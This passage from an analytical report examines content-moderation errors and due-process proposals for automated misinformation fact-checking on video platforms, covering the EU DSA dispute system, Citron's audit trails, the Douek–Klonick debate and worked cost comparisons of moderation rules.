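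Platforms also object to uneven standards. MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025) reports on a paper in which their partnership complained that the bodies lacked consistent expertise, transparent fees and predictable rules on sharing information. HateAid's test supports part of this complaint from the users' side, because the outcome depended heavily on which body received the case. But platforms cause some of the inconsistency. RTR reported that a complicated process for setting up contact with platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases.

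Platforms say they are unsure whether EU data protection law allows them to send surrounding material, such as the video to which a disputed comment replies. The ODS Network says that the duty to engage in good faith provides a legal basis, and that its members ask for as little personal data as possible. The two sides are negotiating a list of what to send for each type of dispute, which would address some of the platforms' concerns.

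They also disagree about which disputes qualify. Some platforms refuse to discuss suspensions that they say were based on the user's behaviour rather than on anything the user posted. The ODS Network accepts this argument for hacking or for running multiple accounts to inflate engagement. It rejects the argument when a platform suspends someone for repeated violations, because each strike resulted from a particular post. On this view, a creator suspended after three misinformation strikes should be able to have all three videos reviewed. The network says refusals based on behaviour have excluded thousands of cases.

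The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission published in November 2026, found that the system was working and developing but needed clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. The problem areas it lists include eligibility, information sharing, fees, compliance with rulings and how platforms tell users that the dispute settlement bodies exist. On 4 December the Commission asked for public evidence on the DSA, including its dispute system, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

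## Proposals for due process

Due process is the legal principle that an authority should tell people why it is acting against them and give them a chance to respond. In the United States it binds the government, not private companies, but scholars and campaigners have applied it to online platforms. Some of their proposals give rights to people whose videos a platform has restricted. Others set requirements for the whole system, which can also reduce missed violations that nobody reports.

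### Notice, records and a fair hearing

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron examined software that American agencies used to cut off welfare benefits and to stop people from boarding planes. Programmers had sometimes changed the law while translating it into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients. People who lost benefits often got notices that didn't explain why, and the officials who heard their appeals tended to assume the computer was right, which psychologists call automation bias.

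Citron's first remedy is an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each small decision the software makes. For the doctor's vaccine video, the trail would include the transcript, the claim the system extracted, the fact-check it matched and the final score. A reviewer could then see that the speech recogniser had dropped the word "not".

Citron would also train hearing officers to recognise automation bias and make them explain in writing how far they relied on the software. These measures mainly reduce false positives, because they help people whom the system has acted against. Testing can reduce both false positives and false negatives. She wants independent experts to write test cases with known answers, and agencies to run them before launch and whenever a policy changes. A platform's test set could include satire, doctors quoting myths, and videos in which a false claim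 is only implied.

Two of Citron's other proposals are harder to apply to automated fact-checking. One is to publish source code, which would help people evade a misinformation filter, and she accepts that public safety may justify secrecy for some systems. The other is to avoid automating decisions that require discretion. Applying a rule against misinformation that "could cause harm" requires a lot of discretion, which supports TikTok's stated practice of sending suspected misinformation to moderators.

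The Santa Clara Principles, which a coalition of organisations, advocates and academics published in May 2018, apply similar ideas directly to platforms. Their three parts are Numbers, Notice and Appeal. According to the Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*, platforms should publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend, and tell each affected user why.

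Notice and Appeal address wrongful removals and suspensions. The numbers in the original version are counts, so they don't measure wrongful or missed interventions. A platform that removes 1,000 videos reports the same total whether 10 or 500 of the removals were wrong. The original principles also do little for someone harmed by a false video that the platform leaves up.

### How much procedure a decision deserves

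American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976, to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. They weigh the person's interest, the reduction in the risk of error that more procedure would bring, and the burden on the government. As a rough formula, more procedure is worthwhile when:

interest at stake × reduction in the risk of error > burden of the procedure

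In the earlier example, a wrongful label caused 1 unit of harm, a wrongful limit on reach 4 and a wrongful removal 10. Suppose 20% of each type of intervention is wrong, and an extra human review would cut this to 5% at a cost of 0.5 units.

| Action | Interest at stake | Expected gain from review | Worth 0.5 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0.15 | No |
| Limit on reach | 4 | 0.60 | Yes, narrowly |
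| Removal | 10 | 1.50 | Yes |

The test also helps determine when the hearing should take place. Courts have required agencies to hold a hearing before they end someone's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which means the government must keep paying during the hearing. Hearing a creator before removing a video that promotes a false cancer cure is a much greater burden, because the video may harm a viewer's health while it stays online.

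For shorter or milder restrictions, *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) is a closer comparison. The Supreme Court decided that pupils facing temporary suspension from school had no right to a full evidentiary hearing. Schools could have afforded hearings for the nine pupils in the case, but they would have had to pay for one in every later case too. A platform could use this reasoning to justify allowing a creator only a short written reply when it limits a video's reach for a day.

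Citron argues that the usual cost-benefit calculation goes wrong for software. Suppose it costs 200 units to find out why a speech recogniser drops the word "not", while only 10 units are at stake in one wrongful removal. If the same fault would have put wrong labels on 1,000 other videos, correcting it saves 1,000 units. A court that looks at one case counts the whole cost of the investigation but only a small part of the benefit.

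This argument is strongest for the software Citron studied, in which an expert could find a wrong rule and rewrite it. Retraining a classifier to stop flagging doctors who quote myths to debunk them may make it miss people who only pretend to do so. The benefit to later cases is therefore less certain, and someone has to test for new errors after each correction.

The *Mathews* test has another weakness for misinformation. It starts from the interest of the person the government acts against, so viewers harmed by a missed video count only as part of the government's interest. Citron saw a related problem in the US "No Fly" list. If a terrorist boarded a plane, officials would probably study the matching software, but if the software flagged a four-year-old, they probably wouldn't. She warns that correcting only one type of error builds bias into the system. Creators' appeals create the opposite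 bias because they reveal only wrongful interventions, so retraining a platform's classifier on those appeals alone would gradually make it too lenient.

### Correcting the system or the case

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that correcting individual errors is the wrong main tool for governing a system as large and changeable as content moderation. It criticises regulators and scholars for picturing moderation as a court that applies rules to one post after another. In Douek's view, that picture leads them to keep adding rights of appeal, although platforms make the important choices earlier, when they design products, set up automated tools and allocate staff. Douek wants the law to regulate those choices through structural and procedural duties.

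Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), a blog post about the draft, gives the example of platforms that removed history videos while trying to purge Holocaust denial. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 1,000 history videos in a month, 280 creators appeal and 200 win. The other 800 videos stay offline, and the classifier makes the same mistake the next month. Changing the classifier could prevent most of the later removals. Those overseeing the design can also look for missed violations without waiting for a complaint.

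In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Kate Klonick (2023), a law professor whose work Douek criticises, replies that scholars never held the simple picture Douek describes, and notes that Douek cites only eight works as evidence that they did. Klonick agrees that moderation is a complex system, but says that individual decisions are essential parts of it. She fears that presenting the future as a choice between old and new approaches could undo protections that advocates fought for. She also objects to Douek's means of enforcement, a new government agency that would oversee the least visible parts of moderation and develop more specific standards for it.

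The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Klonick quotes Douek as wanting reform to be "expanded beyond individual error correction", which leaves room for appeals. But Klonick is right to be concerned about remedies. A better classifier doesn't help the 800 creators whose history videos are already offline unless the platform also finds and restores those videos. Appeals can help it find them, because 200 successful appeals about the same subject are good evidence of a fault.

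A regulator with power over the design of moderation could push platforms to suppress lawful speech without ordering the removal of any particular post. Limiting the regulator to checking error rates and procedures would reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because deciding which error rate is acceptable still affects what people can say.

System-level duties can also become paperwork. Waldman (2022) warned of "managerialism and performative theatre" in *Shifting the Content Moderation Paradigm*, an otherwise enthusiastic review of Douek's draft. The DSA audits show how this could happen, since auditors often confirmed that a platform had a process for finding mistakes without measuring how many mistakes it made.

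*The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) had already combined the two approaches for systems that score people. It proposed that regulators test these systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals be able to challenge decisions based on a wrong score. Both proposals could be applied to fact-checking on video platforms, with regulators' tests covering the errors that no creator or viewer contests.

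### Letting users settle disputes

*Decentralizing Content Moderation* (Chang, Segura and Zhang, 2024) uses game theory to compare ways of sharing decisions between a platform and its users. In the model, a post harms one person by an amount *h* and is worth *v* to the person who posted it. The right outcome is to remove the post if *h* is greater than *v*. When the platform has to decide, it removes the post with a fixed probability *p*, regardless of *h* and *v*.

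The model covers four procedures:

- Under central decision, the platform decides every case itself and users pay nothing.
- Under flagging, the harmed person can pay a cost *c* to send a notice, and the platform then decides.
- Under counter-notice, the poster can also pay *c* to reply. If the poster doesn't reply, the post comes down. If the poster does, the complainant must pay *c* again to get a platform decision or drop the case.
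- Under voting, a notice leads to a vote among all users. The post comes down if enough of them support removal, and otherwise the platform decides.

Chang and colleagues conclude that counter-notice limits over-removal best, voting limits under-removal best and central decision-making burdens users least. Counter-notice works because people show how much they care by accepting the burden of continuing. Those with little at stake give up, so fewer disputes reach a platform that must decide them with little information.

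The following figures come from applying the model to 1,000 disputes. They assume that *h* and *v* are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, that both sides know both values, that *p* is 50% and that each notice costs 0.1. The losses measure how far the outcomes fall short of the right ones. The figures exclude voting because its result depends on how many users the post harms.

| Procedure | Loss from over-removal | Loss from under-removal | Users' costs | Total |
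|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central decision | 83 | 83 | 0 | 167 |
| Flagging | 43 | 84 | 80 | 207 |
| Counter-notice | 18 | 45 | 160 | 223 |

In this example, counter-notice has by far the smallest losses from error but the largest total once the effort users spend arguing is added. Chang and colleagues find the same conflict when they search for the best procedure. If only errors matter, the best one is a repeated counter-notice, in which the two sides keep replying until one gives up. The researchers compare this to the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors argue over an article. If users' effort matters as much as errors, the best procedure is an immediate decision based on the average harm and value of such posts, as in a spam filter.

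The advantage of counter-notice disappears when creators expect to lose. Chang and colleagues rank it best for limiting over-removal at every cost and every removal probability, but their equations don't support this. If the removal probability is 90%, a reply costs 0.1 and raises the poster's expected gain by no more than that, so nobody replies and every post that draws a notice comes down. Under flagging, the platform would leave one in ten of those posts online.

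Voting reduces missed violations only if enough people are harmed to win the vote. Even then, it also removes many harmless posts, because each vote counts equally no matter how little the voter cares. If the harmed group is too small, voting gives the same result as flagging. For example, a false claim about a rare disease might seriously harm a few hundred patients, who would lose any vote among all viewers.

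Another reason the model fits misinformation poorly is that it defines an error as wrongly weighing a post's harm against its value, without directly considering whether the post is true. Someone selling a fake cure may value a video more than any single complainant dislikes it, and would then win a long exchange of notices. Viewers who believe the claim aren't part of the dispute. The model also makes central decision-making look worse than it would be on a platform whose reviewers examine the evidence.

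### Measuring both errors

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* proposes a duty that applies before anyone complains. To justify reading "accuracy" as precision and recall, the paper cites the EU's AI Act, which uses the same word. An expert group whose guidelines inspired that law had noted that accuracy might not be the most suitable measure for every application.

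A regulator or platform would then follow these steps:

1. Choose the standard for judging content, either the law or the platform's own rules. The platform's rules are easier to apply because it already has instructions for its moderators.
2. Choose the content to test. It could be everything visible during the reporting period or only what users reported.
3. Estimate precision from the removals, then recall from a stratified sample of the remaining content. A small pilot sample from each group shows where to check more items.

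The researchers tried this on comments from six Reddit forums in December 2022, checking 400 comments per forum for personal attacks. In a politics forum, about 7% of the visible comments were attacks, and moderators had removed at most about 10% of all attacks. In a legal advice forum, 1.5% of visible comments were attacks, and moderators had removed at most about 84% of all attacks.

Both recall figures are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and assumed they were all attacks. Moderators of the legal forum also remove many off-topic comments. If only one in five of the removed comments was an attack, recall on that forum was about 50%. A platform can check its own removals, so it should avoid this problem by estimating precision before recall.

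The Reddit test covered short comments and a type of violation that people can recognise fairly consistently. Reviewers would need much longer to check a factual claim in a video, and would disagree more often. Measurement also only shows which error is more common, and the platform or a regulator still has to act on the result.

### A health video under four rules

Suppose a video says that a common blood-pressure drug causes dementia. If the claim is false, viewers who believe it may stop taking a drug they need, but if it is true, they need to hear it. The system estimates a 50% chance that the video breaks the misinformation rule, and the video is gaining views.

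To compare rules, imagine 1,000 such videos, of which 500 break the rule. Left alone, each would get 10,000 views on the first day, 20,000 on the second and 70,000 later. A check takes half an hour of staff time, always gives the right answer and finishes within a day. A restored video gets all the views it would have had from then on. The platform could follow one of these rules:

- Act first and hear later. It removes all 1,000 videos at once, and 150 innocent creators and 50 others appeal.
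- Limit reach while checking. It cuts each video's views by 70% for a day and checks all of them.
- Hear first. It leaves the videos alone, gives each creator a day to reply and then takes a day to check.
- Review by random audit. It leaves the videos online and checks 100 of them at random.

| Rule | Wait for a person's decision | Staff hours | Innocent videos left offline | Violations left online | Views lost by innocent videos | Views of violations |
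|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act first | 1 day, after an appeal | 100 | 350 | 0 | 36.5 million | 0 |
| Limit reach | 1 day | 500 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Hear first | 2 days | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 million |
| Random audit | 1 day, for one video in ten | 50 | 0 | 450 | 0 | 45.5 million |

If staff time is available, limiting reach is the best choice across a wide range of views about how harmful each kind of error is. Compared with acting first, it allows 1.5 million more views of violations but preserves 33 million views of innocent videos. Acting first would be better only if a view of a violation did more than 22 times as much harm as the loss of a view of an innocent video. Hearing the creator first would be better than limiting reach only if losing a view of an innocent video were almost four times as harmful as a view of a violation.

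If the platform has only 100 staff hours, it can check 200 of the videos, and the other 800 stay limited indefinitely. Innocent videos then lose 28.7 million views, and violating videos get 12.3 million. A temporary limit therefore needs a deadline, by which the platform must either rule on the video or lift the limit.

Hearing the creator first is the option most weakened by the rising views, because two thirds of the views it allows come on the second day. It would work better if the video spread slowly or if creators had an hour to reply instead of a day. The extra delay might also be worthwhile when a creator has evidence that a reviewer couldn't easily find, such as an unpublished safety notice.

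The random audit leaves the most violations online but takes the least staff time. Unlike appeals, it shows what share of videos with this score break the rule, to within about 10 percentage points if staff check 100 videos. If the platform acted first and audited the removals, it would also learn how many innocent creators hadn't appealed. A platform could limit the reach of the fastest-rising videos, check them, and spend its remaining staff hours auditing the others.

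### Which proposals are already law

EU law has adopted much of the individual-rights approach and part of the measurement proposal.

| Proposal | Error it mainly reduces | Position under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and an appeal | False positives | Required for removals and limits on reach |
| A person involved in appeals | False positives | Required |
| Training and written reasons to counter automation bias | False positives | Not specified |
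| Tests before launch | Both | Risk assessments and audits, but no set tests |
| Precision and recall | Measures both | Required in the reporting template, with sampling left open |
| Published error targets | Both | Not required |
| A hearing before the platform acts | False positives | Not required |

American copyright law already has a counter-notice procedure. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a user can contest a takedown, and a copyright owner who wants the material to stay offline must then go to court. This procedure would be hard to copy for misinformation, because usually no one has both the right and the money to sue over a false health claim.

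Error targets are the clearest gap in the table. The targets Agarwal and colleagues propose would give Douek's system-level oversight something definite to check, if they covered recall as well as precision.

The DSA lets software recommend an answer to an appeal but not decide it alone. Citron's concern about automation bias applies here, because a reviewer who sees the recommendation first may accept it without checking. A platform could test for this by occasionally giving reviewers a recommendation it knows to be wrong. If the software is wrong in 10% of appeals and reviewers accept 80% of its wrong recommendations, 8% of appeals end in a mistake. If reviewers watch the video and record their own view before seeing the recommendation, and then accept only 30% of the wrong ones, the figure falls to 3%, provided that they don't overrule correct recommendations.
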